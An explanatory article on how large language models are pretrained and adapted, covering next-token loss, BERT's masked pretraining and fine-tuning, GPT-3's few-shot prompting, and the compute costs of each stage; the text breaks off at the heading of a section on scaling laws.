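# Pretraining and adaptation of large language models, and what they mean for safety and development cost

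## What pretraining and adaptation are

Pretraining and adaptation are the two broad stages in which developers make a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text by training on a very large general corpus, which takes weeks or months on a thousand or more specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage of text but has had little or no training in answering questions or following instructions. Adaptation is everything developers then do to fit the base model to a use. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, or leave its parameters unchanged and write instructions into its input. Post-training is all the training a developer does between pretraining and release.

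One base model can serve many uses, so the high cost of pretraining is spread over everything that people build on it. Researchers took most of the 2010s to develop this approach, while working on much simpler problems than conversation, such as sorting film reviews and picking out names in news reports.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Yang's *Lecture 6*, from Stanford's course on language processing, describes byte-pair encoding, a common way to choose them. The procedure starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It then repeatedly joins the two neighbouring symbols that occur together most often in a corpus and adds the result to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants, typically tens of thousands of entries. A common word like "hat" becomes one token, while a rare or misspelt word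 is split into pieces, such as "la" and "ern" for "laern", or at worst into single letters.

The network computes a prediction from a sequence of tokens using its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. According to *Language Models*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, almost all pretrained language models use a design called the Transformer. A Transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes, for every position, how relevant each earlier position is and mixes in the earlier vectors in proportion to their relevance. A small network then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at each position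 to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The main earlier design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, which makes links between distant words harder to capture.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the predictions are. That measure is the loss, and for next-token prediction it is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

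Here T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave to that token on the basis of the tokens before it. The sum runs over all T positions and the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose that "The cat sleeps" is three tokens long and that a half-trained model gives them these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
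| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| cat | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| sleeps | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The right-hand column adds up to 9.21, and the loss is a third of that, 3.07. The probability of the whole sentence is 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.0001, and −log 0.0001 is also 9.21. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the probability of text that people wrote. If further training raises the probability of "sleeps" from 0.05 to 0.20, the loss falls to 2.61. Researchers often quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3.07 is a perplexity of about 21.5, the same uncertainty as choosing evenly among 21 or 22 tokens at every position.

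The loss comes down by gradient steps. For every parameter, the training program computes a slope, meaning how much and in which direction the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The full list of slopes is the gradient, ∇L. The program then moves all the parameters a little way downhill:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

where θ stands for the parameters and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter that stands at 0.500 and has a slope of 2 moves to 0.498. Pretraining repeats this step a very large number of times on batch after batch of text. Fine-tuning uses the same step, with other data and a better starting point. Developers count the total work in FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

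Pretraining is possible at scale because it uses unlabelled data, which is plain text that needs no manual preparation beyond collection and cleaning. Labelled data are examples to which someone has attached the right answer, such as a film review marked "positive". In next-token prediction, the right answer at each position is the next token in the text, so an ordinary web page supplies hundreds of training examples without anyone labelling it.

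### A system for every task

For a long time researchers had no general model to start from, so they built a separate system for each task and trained it on data labelled for that task. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) describes this practice for four standard tasks. The usual training sets were about 204,000 labelled words of Reuters news text for finding the names of people and places, and about 950,000 words from the *Wall Street Journal* for marking who did what to whom in a sentence. Researchers also designed the inputs by hand, first by intuition and then by trial and error. The best name-finding system in a 2003 contest used prefixes and suffixes, a large gazetteer, and the output of two other name-finding systems. Harder tasks needed more of this manual design, and each new task required new research as well as new labels.

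Collobert and colleagues tried a plain neural network with almost none of these aids. At finding names, it scored an F1 of 81.47, against 89.31 for the best comparable system (F1 combines the share of true names a system finds with the share of its finds that are right, and 100 is perfect). They traced the problem to words that appeared too rarely in the labelled data for the network to learn anything about them. So they first trained a network on about 852 million words of unlabelled text to score genuine snippets above snippets whose middle word had been replaced. They then copied its word vectors into the name-finder and trained that as before, which raised F1 to 88.67. The pretraining took about seven weeks, while training a name-finder took about an hour.

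### From word vectors to whole networks

That experiment reused only the network's first layer, a table with one vector for each word. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, reduced the network to little more than this table, which cut the computation enough to learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors also carry meaning. In an example the paper cites, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is closest to the vector for "queen".

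According to Yang's lecture, pretrained word vectors were the normal starting point until about 2017. Each word had a single vector, so in Yang's example, "I record the record", both uses of "record" get the same one. The model had to learn everything about context from the task's own labelled examples, because the rest of the network still started from random numbers.

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, pretrained the rest of the network too. They trained an LSTM on unlabelled text, either to predict the next word or to read a document and reproduce it, then used all its weights to initialize a classifier. On IMDB film reviews, the reproduction method cut the error rate from 13.50% to 7.24%. Next-word prediction did slightly worse (the paper gives 7.64% in one place and 8.98% in another), but still far better than starting from random weights. However, the pretraining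 text came mostly from the task itself or from similar text. On a second set of reviews, the large gain came only when they added 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon.

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained on about 30 million sentences of general text but did not reuse the network in the same way. Their system, ELMo, consists of one LSTM that predicts the next word and another that runs backwards and predicts the previous one. They froze both. For each word in a sentence, ELMo gives the task's own system a weighted mix of the vectors from all its layers, so the two uses of "record" now get different vectors. Adding ELMo raised F1 on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, from 81.1 to 85.8, and it beat the previous best results on all six tasks they tried. Each task still needed a purpose-built network on top,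 trained from scratch.

*Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) introduced ULMFiT, a method that removed the need to design a separate architecture for each task. Howard and Ruder pretrained an LSTM on 103 million words of Wikipedia, trained it further on text from the target task, then added new output layers and fine-tuned the whole network as a classifier. With 100 labelled film reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it was also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled reviews. Howard and Ruder thought earlier attempts had failed because of poor technique. Fine-tuning too aggressively erases what the network learned in pretraining, so they used smaller learning rates for the lower layers and unfroze the layers one at a time, starting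 from the top. They noted that pretraining was the most expensive stage but "only needs to be performed once".

In June 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues combined these pieces in the model now known as GPT-1, described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained a Transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, reaching a perplexity of 18.4 (a loss of about 2.91). They reused the entire network for each task. If a task had several parts, such as a passage, a question and a possible answer, they joined them into one sequence with marker tokens in between. The only new parameters were therefore one output layer and the vectors for the markers. Three passes through the labelled data were usually enough. GPT-1 beat the previous best result on 9 of 12 datasets, often against systems built for that one task.

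In the same paper, GPT-1 averaged 74.7 across eight tests, while an identical Transformer trained on the tasks without pretraining averaged 59.9 and a pretrained LSTM averaged 69.1. So most of the advantage came from pretraining, and a smaller part from the new architecture. On one small dataset of about 2,500 examples, however, GPT-1's accuracy was 56.0%, below the 61.7% of an older system trained on several tasks at once.

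OpenAI, where the authors worked, listed the expense among the method's drawbacks. Pretraining had taken a month on 8 graphics processors (GPUs), each capable of 12 trillion operations a second and busy about a third of the time, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. OpenAI replied that this "only has to be done once" and said it was releasing the model so that others could skip the step.

### The stages of a present-day model

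The two steps of 2018 have since become at least five. Most leading developers keep their recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a sequence that is fairly typical:

1. Pretraining takes a network with random parameters and up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, and gives a model that predicts text well.
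2. Midtraining takes that model and 100 billion tokens of better and more specialised text, heavy in mathematics and code, and gives the finished base model once a short extra phase on long documents has extended the length of input it can handle.
3. Supervised fine-tuning takes the base model and a set of prompts with written-out answers, and gives a model that replies to a prompt instead of merely continuing it.
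4. Preference training takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and gives a model that leans towards the better kind.
5. Reinforcement learning takes prompts and a way of scoring answers, for instance by checking a sum or running a piece of code, and gives a model whose own answers score higher.

Midtraining is the newest stage. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice as widespread in leading systems. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, point out that the term has no standard definition. They use it for a phase that mixes specialised data into general data, with a dataset smaller than the one for pretraining and larger than the one for fine-tuning. In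 their tests on small models, a midtraining mix that was one-fifth code made later fine-tuning on code markedly more effective, while a mix with general instructions had almost no effect.

The line between base models and adapted models has blurred. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare for post-training, so the Olmo 3 base model had already been trained on both when that stage began. The order of the stages can also vary. In one experimental variant, they went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

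### One long run and many short ones

Making the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs. About 47 of those days went to the base model and about 9 to post-training, which included running each post-training stage several times with different settings. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the total cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour.

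Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the GPU-hours for the same family of models. The 32-billion-parameter base took 1,120,912. The institute made two products from it, a reasoning model and a model for ordinary chat. Further post-training took 96,561 GPU-hours for the reasoning model, about a twelfth of the base's total, and 7,128 for the chat model, well under a hundredth. These fractions slightly understate post-training because the paper counts one round of supervised fine-tuning as part of the shared base, but pretraining alone still took about 1.05 million hours. Most of the gap between the two products comes from reinforcement learning, whose share of the work has been growing.

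These costs cover only the final runs. Across the whole project, 82% of GPU-hours went on trials, comparisons and failures, excluding the generation of synthetic training data. The share was 68.5% for pretraining and above 91% for every post-training stage, which means at least ten hours of experiments for each hour of the run that produced the released model. Post-training therefore costs much more than its final runs suggest, but that spending covers many attempts. A team can run a full post-training recipe, look at the result and try again the same week. Ettinger and colleagues made their pretraining decisions using much smaller models, then committed to one full-size run. If they had found a fault in the finished base model, repeating that run would have taken another month and a half.

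## BERT and GPT-3: reusing one model by fine-tuning and by prompting

GPT-1 had shown that one pretrained Transformer could serve many tasks with little redesign. Two later models shaped how people reuse such a network. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced the first in *BERT* (2018), and it made fine-tuning the standard method. Anyone could download the pretrained network and fine-tune it on their own labelled examples, usually within an hour or so. Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI described the second, GPT-3, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It could do many tasks without further training, using only the instructions and examples in its prompt, the text a user gives the model as input.

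### Pretraining by filling in blanks

GPT-1 predicts each token from the tokens before it, so the vector it computes for a word doesn't reflect the words that follow. This is a handicap in tasks such as finding the answer to a question in a paragraph, where the words after a phrase can matter as much as the words before it. Devlin and colleagues wanted a network that uses the context on both sides of every token, which next-token prediction rules out. If the network could attend to later tokens, the token to predict would be among its inputs, and it could copy that token instead of learning to predict it.

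They got round the problem by hiding some of the tokens. BERT stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, an encoder being a Transformer that reads a whole passage in both directions and produces a vector for each token instead of new text. For each training passage, the procedure is:

1. Choose 15% of the token positions at random.
2. At 80% of the chosen positions, replace the token with a special mask marker. At 10%, replace it with a random token. At the remaining 10%, leave it alone.
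3. Run the altered passage through the network and predict the original token at every chosen position.

In the paper's example the passage is "my dog is hairy" and the chosen word is "hairy". Eight times in ten the network receives "my dog is" and a blank, one time in ten it receives something like "my dog is apple", and one time in ten it receives the sentence intact. In all three cases the right answer is "hairy". The loss has the same form as before, but the average runs over the chosen positions only:

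L = −(1/|M|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the positions i in M

Here M is the set of chosen positions, |M| is the number of them, xᵢ is the original token at position i, and x̃ is the whole altered passage, including the tokens on both sides of i. A passage of 512 tokens gives about 77 predictions, whereas next-token prediction gives one at nearly every position. BERT therefore learns slightly more slowly per step, but on one large test it overtook a left-to-right version almost immediately.

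The 80/10/10 rule is needed because the mask marker never appears in the text that people later use BERT on. A network that had learned to do useful work only at masked positions would be poorly prepared for ordinary sentences. Under the rule, any token might be a random substitute, and any visible token might be one the network has to predict, so training pushes the network to compute a useful vector at every position. In practice the rule matters less than this reasoning suggests. When Devlin and colleagues used the mask marker every time, accuracy after fine-tuning on a large test of inference between sentences was 84.3%, against 84.2% with the rule. The rule helped more when they froze BERT and used its vectors as inputs to a system for finding names, where F1 was 94.9 with the rule and 94.0 without it.

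BERT's second pretraining task was next-sentence prediction. Each training passage consists of two stretches of text. Half the time the second stretch follows the first in the source document, and otherwise it comes from elsewhere in the corpus. The network must decide whether the two were originally consecutive. For example, a sentence about a man going to a shop might be paired with the next sentence, about buying milk, or with an unrelated one about penguins. Devlin and colleagues added this task because many applications depend on how two sentences relate, which predicting single words does not directly teach. The finished model was right 97% to 98% of the time on this task.

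Google researchers trained BERT in two sizes, BERT-Base with 110 million parameters and BERT-Large with 340 million, on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Each model trained for one million steps, or about 40 passes through the corpus. This took four days on 16 of Google's TPU chips (processors designed for neural networks) for BERT-Base, and four days on 64 chips for BERT-Large.

### Fine-tuning on one task, step by step

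One of the standard tests for such models is RTE, short for Recognizing Textual Entailment. Each item is a passage and a claim, and the task is to decide whether the passage supports the claim. In one item, the passage is about a bet on the existence and mass of the top quark, a particle that physicists discovered in 1995. The claim is that the top quark is the last of the six kinds of quark that the standard model of physics predicts. The correct label is "not supported". The claim may well be true, but the passage does not establish it. Fine-tuning BERT-Large on this item works as follows:

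1. Join the two texts into one sequence, with an opening marker at the front and a separator between passage and claim. Each token's input vector is the sum of three vectors, for the token itself, for its position, and for which of the two texts it belongs to.
2. Run the sequence through all 24 layers and take the final vector at the opening marker. Call it C. It has 1,024 numbers.
3. Multiply C by a new output layer, a table of 2 × 1,024 numbers that starts out random. This gives one score per label. Suppose the scores are 0.4 for "supported" and 1.6 for "not supported".
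4. Turn the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. That gives 0.23 and 0.77.
5. Compute the loss from the probability of the correct label, −log 0.77 = 0.26, and take a gradient step that adjusts the output layer and all 340 million pretrained parameters.

The output layer adds only 2,048 new weights, so nearly everything the classifier uses was already in the model after pretraining. Fine-tuning for three passes through RTE's roughly 2,500 training examples, in batches of 32, takes fewer than 240 steps, compared with a million for pretraining.

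Other tasks need only a different output layer. To classify a single sentence, a developer leaves out the second text. To tag names, the new layer classifies every token's vector instead of C. For SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of the paragraph, the only new parameters are two vectors. One scores each token as a possible start of the answer, and the other as a possible end. The system returns the stretch with the highest combined score.

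Pretraining BERT-Large took four days on 16 Cloud TPUs (units of four chips each), or 1,536 unit-hours. According to Devlin and colleagues, anyone with the pretrained model could reproduce every result in the paper in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, or a few hours on a GPU. Google published the pretrained model, so users had to pay only for fine-tuning.

### What BERT gained, and from which part

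The main benchmark was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of nine tasks that includes RTE. Devlin and colleagues left out one faulty task and reported scores for the other eight. The table shows five of these scores, most of which are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Training examples | Best before GPT-1 | GPT-1 | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
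| MNLI: does one sentence imply, contradict or leave open another? | 392,000 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| SST-2: is a comment on a film positive? | 67,000 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| CoLA: is a sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 3,500 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| RTE: does a passage support a claim? | 2,500 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
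| Average of all eight | | 74.0 | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

On RTE, where GPT-1 was weak, BERT-Large scored 14 points higher, twice its lead in average score. On SQuAD, several BERT models combined reached an F1 of 93.2, above the human score of 91.2.

BERT-Base has about the same size and design as GPT-1, so its lead of 4.5 points looks like a clean measure of reading in both directions. It isn't quite, because BERT also trained on about four times as much text and processed four times as many words per step. Devlin and colleagues therefore pretrained further versions of BERT-Base on identical data, removing one ingredient at a time:

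| Version | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT-Base | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Without next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Also left-to-right only | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 77.8 |

QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Restricting attention to earlier tokens lowered the model's score by about 9 points on MRPC and 10 on SQuAD, but by less than 2 on MNLI and only half a point on SST-2, which is not in the table. Two-way reading helps most when the model has to locate something in a passage or compare two texts closely, and it makes little difference when judging the tone of a film review.

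More surprisingly, a larger model did better even with only a few thousand labelled examples. Growing the model from 3 layers to 24 raised accuracy on MRPC from 79.8% to 87.8%, almost as large a gain as on MNLI, which has 392,000 examples. One would expect a very large network to do badly on a dataset as small as MRPC, because it has far more parameters than the data could determine. Devlin and colleagues suggest that, because fine-tuning introduces so few new parameters, even a task with a tiny dataset can benefit from what a larger model learned in pretraining.

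However, fine-tuning BERT-Large on small datasets sometimes went badly for no obvious reason. The team repeated the fine-tuning several times, each time with the data in a different order and a new random output layer, and kept the run that did best on held-out examples.

### RoBERTa, T5 and the encoders still in use

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) showed that Google had stopped training BERT too soon. They kept BERT-Large's architecture and masking objective, but used 160 GB of text instead of 16 GB, much larger batches, and a new random choice of masked tokens each time the model saw a passage. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 86.6% to 90.2%. Most of that gain came from a better procedure and more training on the original 16 GB. They also dropped next-sentence prediction, which left results the same or slightly better. This contradicts BERT's own ablation, and Liu and colleagues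 suspect that the earlier test removed the task but still trained the network on the paired passages designed for it. Researchers had credited better objectives for several rival methods' gains over BERT, but *RoBERTa* raises the question of how much of those gains came from more data and longer training.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, which removed even the separate output layer by turning every task into text in and text out. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the model learns to write "Das ist gut." Given a passage and a claim that follows from it, it learns to write "entailment". The same model, loss function and training procedure then work for translation, summarising and classification. T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a second stack of layers that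 writes the output. In pretraining, it learns to write out stretches of text that the researchers removed from web pages. The largest version had 11 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, it scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE on which people score 89.8. Raffel and colleagues also found that updating all the parameters in fine-tuning worked better than updating only some of them, though it took the most computation.

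Encoders like BERT cannot hold a conversation, but they remain common in systems that must process a lot of text cheaply. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) report that encoders are used to turn documents and queries into vectors for search engines, find relevant passages to put into a chatbot's prompt, sort texts into categories, and detect toxic prompts before a larger model answers them. When the paper appeared in December 2024, more than half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were encoders for search. Many such systems still ran on the original BERT, so Warner and colleagues built a replacement, ModernBERT. It has at most 395 million parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and accepts 8,192 tokens at a time, compared with BERT's 512. It is still pretrained by filling in blanks, with 30% of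 tokens masked, but without next-sentence prediction, which *RoBERTa* had already dropped. Developers continue to specialise these models. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025), for example, adapted ModernBERT to medical text. In its speed tests, ModernBERT processed about 71,000 tokens a second on documents of 8,192 tokens, while the old BERT, limited to short inputs, processed about 98,000.

### GPT-3 and the task in the prompt

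Fine-tuning still requires labelled examples, typically thousands or more, for every new task. Brown and colleagues saw this as the main limit on how useful language models could be, since nobody has a dataset for most of the things people might want, such as criticising a short story. They also worried that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset would pick up accidental regularities in it, so that its test score would overstate its ability at the task. They pointed out that people usually need only an instruction and perhaps an example or two to do a new task.

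Their alternative relies on next-token prediction. If a text contains several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and ends with another English sentence, the most probable continuation is a French translation. A model that predicts text well enough should therefore do a task that the prompt sets up. GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, had 1.5 billion parameters and did this only weakly. It answered 4% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Brown and colleagues thought a much larger model would do better, partly because loss had fallen smoothly as models grew, a pattern called a scaling law.

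GPT-3 has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as BERT-Large. Like GPT-1, it predicts text from left to right, and it can take 2,048 tokens of input. It trained on 300 billion tokens, about 60% from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. The team sampled the sources they considered better more often, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the web crawl. They also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same number of tokens to measure the effect of size alone.

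They tested each model in three ways. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. The parameters stay the same throughout. One of the tasks was to unscramble words whose first and last letters are in place:

| Setting | What the prompt contains | GPT-3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word: skicts = | 2.3% |
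| One-shot | The instruction, then "criroptuon = corruption", then "skicts =" | 8.6% |
| Few-shot | The instruction, then 100 solved words, then "skicts =" | 15.1% |

The model should continue with "sticks". For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the researchers chose the answer to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability. For the item about the top quark, the prompt contains the passage, the claim, the words "True or False?" and a cue for the answer, and the system compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". BERT made this choice with an output layer added for fine-tuning, whereas GPT-3 uses only parameters learned in pretraining.

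### Where prompting matched fine-tuned systems

GPT-3 did best on tests of knowledge and on finishing a text. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, such as which artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*. GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with 64. The 11-billion-parameter T5, fine-tuned on such questions, scored 50.1%. A fine-tuned system that could look up passages in 21 million documents scored 68.0%, which GPT-3 matched with one example and beat with 64, without looking anything up. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, compared with a previous best of 68.0%.

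GPT-3 did less well on the other two tests of factual knowledge. It scored 41.5% on WebQuestions, against 44.7% for the best fine-tuned system that also answered without looking anything up, and 29.9% on Natural Questions, against 36.6%.

SuperGLUE allows the most direct comparison with BERT. GPT-3 had 32 examples of each task in its prompt:

| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned system |
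|---|---|---|---|
| COPA: choose the likelier cause or effect | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| WSC: find what a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| BoolQ: answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| RTE: does a passage support a claim? | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC: does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| SuperGLUE average | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

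Without any training on the tasks, GPT-3 scored slightly higher on average than BERT-Large but 17 points below the best fine-tuned system. Its results varied widely across tasks. It came within 3 points of the best score on COPA but did no better than chance on WiC. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the WiC prompt, and none helped.

GPT-3 was generally weak at natural language inference, the kind of task in RTE and MNLI. ANLI is a set of inference problems designed to fool language models. In its first round, GPT-3 got 36.8% right with examples in the prompt. Guessing gives about 33%, and the best fine-tuned system scored 73.8%. GPT-3 did a little better on the third round, closing almost half the gap between guessing and the best score. It also did badly on some reading tests, including RACE, a set of English exams from Chinese schools. It scored 46.8% on the high-school questions,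 compared with 90.0% for the best fine-tuned system.

Most of these failures involve comparing two pieces of text or going back over a passage. In BERT's ablation, left-to-right training hurt performance most on similar tasks, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the one-way design may explain the failures. They did not test this because they had no two-way model of similar size. The scores all date from 2020 and do not show what current models can do.

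A bug in the filter also left some test material in the training data, though the team's own analysis found little effect on scores for most tests.

### The few-shot gain grows with size

Larger models scored higher in every setting and tended to gain more from the examples in the prompt. The table gives average scores on SuperGLUE's development set, and accuracy on a task where the model must remove random punctuation and spaces from a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession".

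| Parameters | SuperGLUE, zero-shot | SuperGLUE, few-shot | Gain | Stripping symbols, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 50.2 | 9.6 | 0.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 60.0 | 10.4 | 4.2% |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 66.9 | 12.5 | 27.3% |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 73.2 | 15.0 | 67.2% |

The same tendency is more extreme on LAMBADA. The researchers wrote the few-shot examples as sentences with a blank at the end, to show that the answer should be a single word. This format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. The smallest model apparently could not recognize the pattern, so the unfamiliar format only made the task harder.

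Larger models do not always gain more from examples, though. On TriviaQA, the examples added 16 points for the 13-billion-parameter model but only 7 for GPT-3, which already did well without them. Averaged over 42 tests, few-shot accuracy rises faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy, but Brown and colleagues warn against treating that average as a rigorous measure.

### What the examples in a prompt do

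Brown and colleagues named this ability in-context learning, but noted that the name leaves open whether the model learns anything. One possible explanation is that the prompt only identifies a task the model can already do. Pretraining included translations, quizzes, sums and news stories, and the model uses the examples in the prompt to infer which of these the text resembles.

GPT-3's own results are good evidence for this. Adding a single translated sentence to the prompt improved translation by more than 7 points on average on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. No one can learn French, German or Romanian from one sentence, so the ability must have come from pretraining, and the example must have helped in some other way, such as by showing what kind of text should follow. Two-digit addition went from 77% correct with no examples to nearly 100% with one. When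 the team gave GPT-3 only the opening of a news article, it often continued with replies, as if the opening were a tweet. When the prompt included three complete articles, it reliably wrote a fourth.

The made-up tasks are harder to explain in this way. GPT-3 could hardly unscramble words without examples, but it improved steadily as it was given more. Scrambled words are unlikely to be common on the web, so Brown and colleagues conclude that the model seems to learn these tasks from the prompt, though they admit that they cannot be certain what the training data contained. GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sentence after one definition. Given that a "Burringo" is a very fast car, it wrote about a father who drives one to work. But after 100 examples of words spelled backwards, it still restored fewer than 1% of new ones, possibly because the model receives tokens and not letters.

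Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum from recognising a familiar task to learning a new one, and they expect GPT-3's place on it to vary from task to task. That seems the fairest reading of their results.

Another explanation involves attention heads, the attention mechanisms that operate side by side in each Transformer layer. Some of them, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came next there. If a text already contains "Burringo car", such a head makes "car" more likely after the next "Burringo". In a few-shot prompt for RTE, the cue for an answer occurs 32 times, each time followed by "True" or "False". Copying from those places is enough to ensure that the model's next word is one of the two.

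Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued for this account in 2022. They found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, and that models abruptly get better at using earlier context at the same time. In small models made only of attention layers, they also showed that the heads cause much of the improvement. For larger models, their evidence was mostly that the two changes coincided. Literal copying also can't explain every case. It can supply the words "True" and "False" but not choose between them, and the right translation of a new sentence is usually nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some heads match patterns that are similar rather than identical, which would explain more cases. The two accounts are compatible, since a model could use copying heads to help identify the task.

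### Fine-tuning and prompting compared

Prompting needs far less labelled data than fine-tuning. In the SuperGLUE comparison, the fine-tuned BERT-Large trained on 125,000 examples, while GPT-3 used 32 for each of eight tasks, or 256 in total. GPT-3 overtook BERT-Large with fewer than eight examples per task. But GPT-3 is also 500 times larger, and Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune it, so their results cannot separate the effect of prompting from the effect of size. A fine-tuned T5 model with 11 billion parameters, a sixteenth of GPT-3's count, scored 17 points higher than GPT-3 on SuperGLUE. In 2020, fine-tuning therefore still gave much better results for those who had the labelled data.

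Setting up a new task was inexpensive with either method. Fine-tuning BERT took an hour or less on one machine, plus labelling, which could easily cost more than the computing. Each task also needed its own stored copy of the model, though later low-rank fine-tuning methods reduce that copy to a small set of added numbers. GPT-3 required only the time to write a prompt, and a single copy of the model could serve every task at once.

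The small fine-tuned model needs far less computation per query. Running a Transformer takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3 needs about 350 billion FLOP per token and BERT-Large about 0.7 billion, a 500-fold difference. Few-shot prompts add to this, since the model has to process the examples as well as the question. If a question is 60 tokens long and the examples fill the rest of the 2,048-token window, GPT-3 processes 34 times as many tokens as BERT and uses about 17,000 times as much computation. Software can store the work done on examples that stay the same from one query to the next, which removes much of the 34-fold increase but doesn't reduce the 500-fold difference per token. The gap hardly matters for a few hundred queries, but it is decisive for a search engine that has to process millions of documents, which is why encoders such as BERT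 are still used. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3 was expensive and inconvenient to run, and suggested distillation, which here means training a small model to imitate the large one on a single task.

Fine-tuning and prompting are unreliable in different ways. A fine-tuned classifier can only give one of the labels it trained on, and its developer can measure its accuracy on held-out examples before using it. However, training can go wrong on small datasets, and the classifier may have learned accidental features of the data, which a test drawn from the same source won't reveal. Brown and colleagues argued that prompting reduces this second risk, because so few examples give the model little chance to pick up a narrow pattern. But results from prompting depend on the format of the prompt, as with the blanks in LAMBADA, and it was hard to predict which tasks would work. GPT-3 came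 close to the record on COPA but failed at WiC, for no reason that is obvious from the WiC task itself.

A developer whose GPT-3 prompt did not work had few remedies. Someone using BERT could collect more labelled data, but once a GPT-3 developer had filled the context window and tried rewording the prompt, the main hope was a better base model. The eight models in the GPT-3 paper share nearly the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, and the largest did best on almost every test, so the obvious way to get a better model was to make the next pretraining run bigger.

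## What more pretraining buys: scaling laws, Gopher and Chinchilla

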